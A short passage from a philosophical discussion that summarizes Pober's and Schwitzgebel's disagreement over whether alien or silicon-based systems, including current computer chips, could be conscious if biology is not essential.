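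The 20 percent figure is a stipulation, as they acknowledge, and the principle is only a default assumption until we have evidence against it. Someone who already has good reason to think that our chemistry is essential to consciousness could reject the conclusion. But the failure of the replacement argument isn't such a reason. It shows at most that other materials can't do exactly what ours do, and alien brains would do different things anyway.

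Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about what follows for computer chips. Pober thinks we should assume that a material can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can, and he thinks their argument gives no such reason for the chips we have now. This doesn't commit him to saying that consciousness requires biology. Schwitzgebel replies that once we accept that our own materials aren't essential, excluding silicon seems arbitrary. He thinks anyone who excludes it must argue either that silicon can't support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour or that it is worse than carbon in some other way that matters to consciousness. He considers the failure of the replacement argument very weak evidence for either claim.
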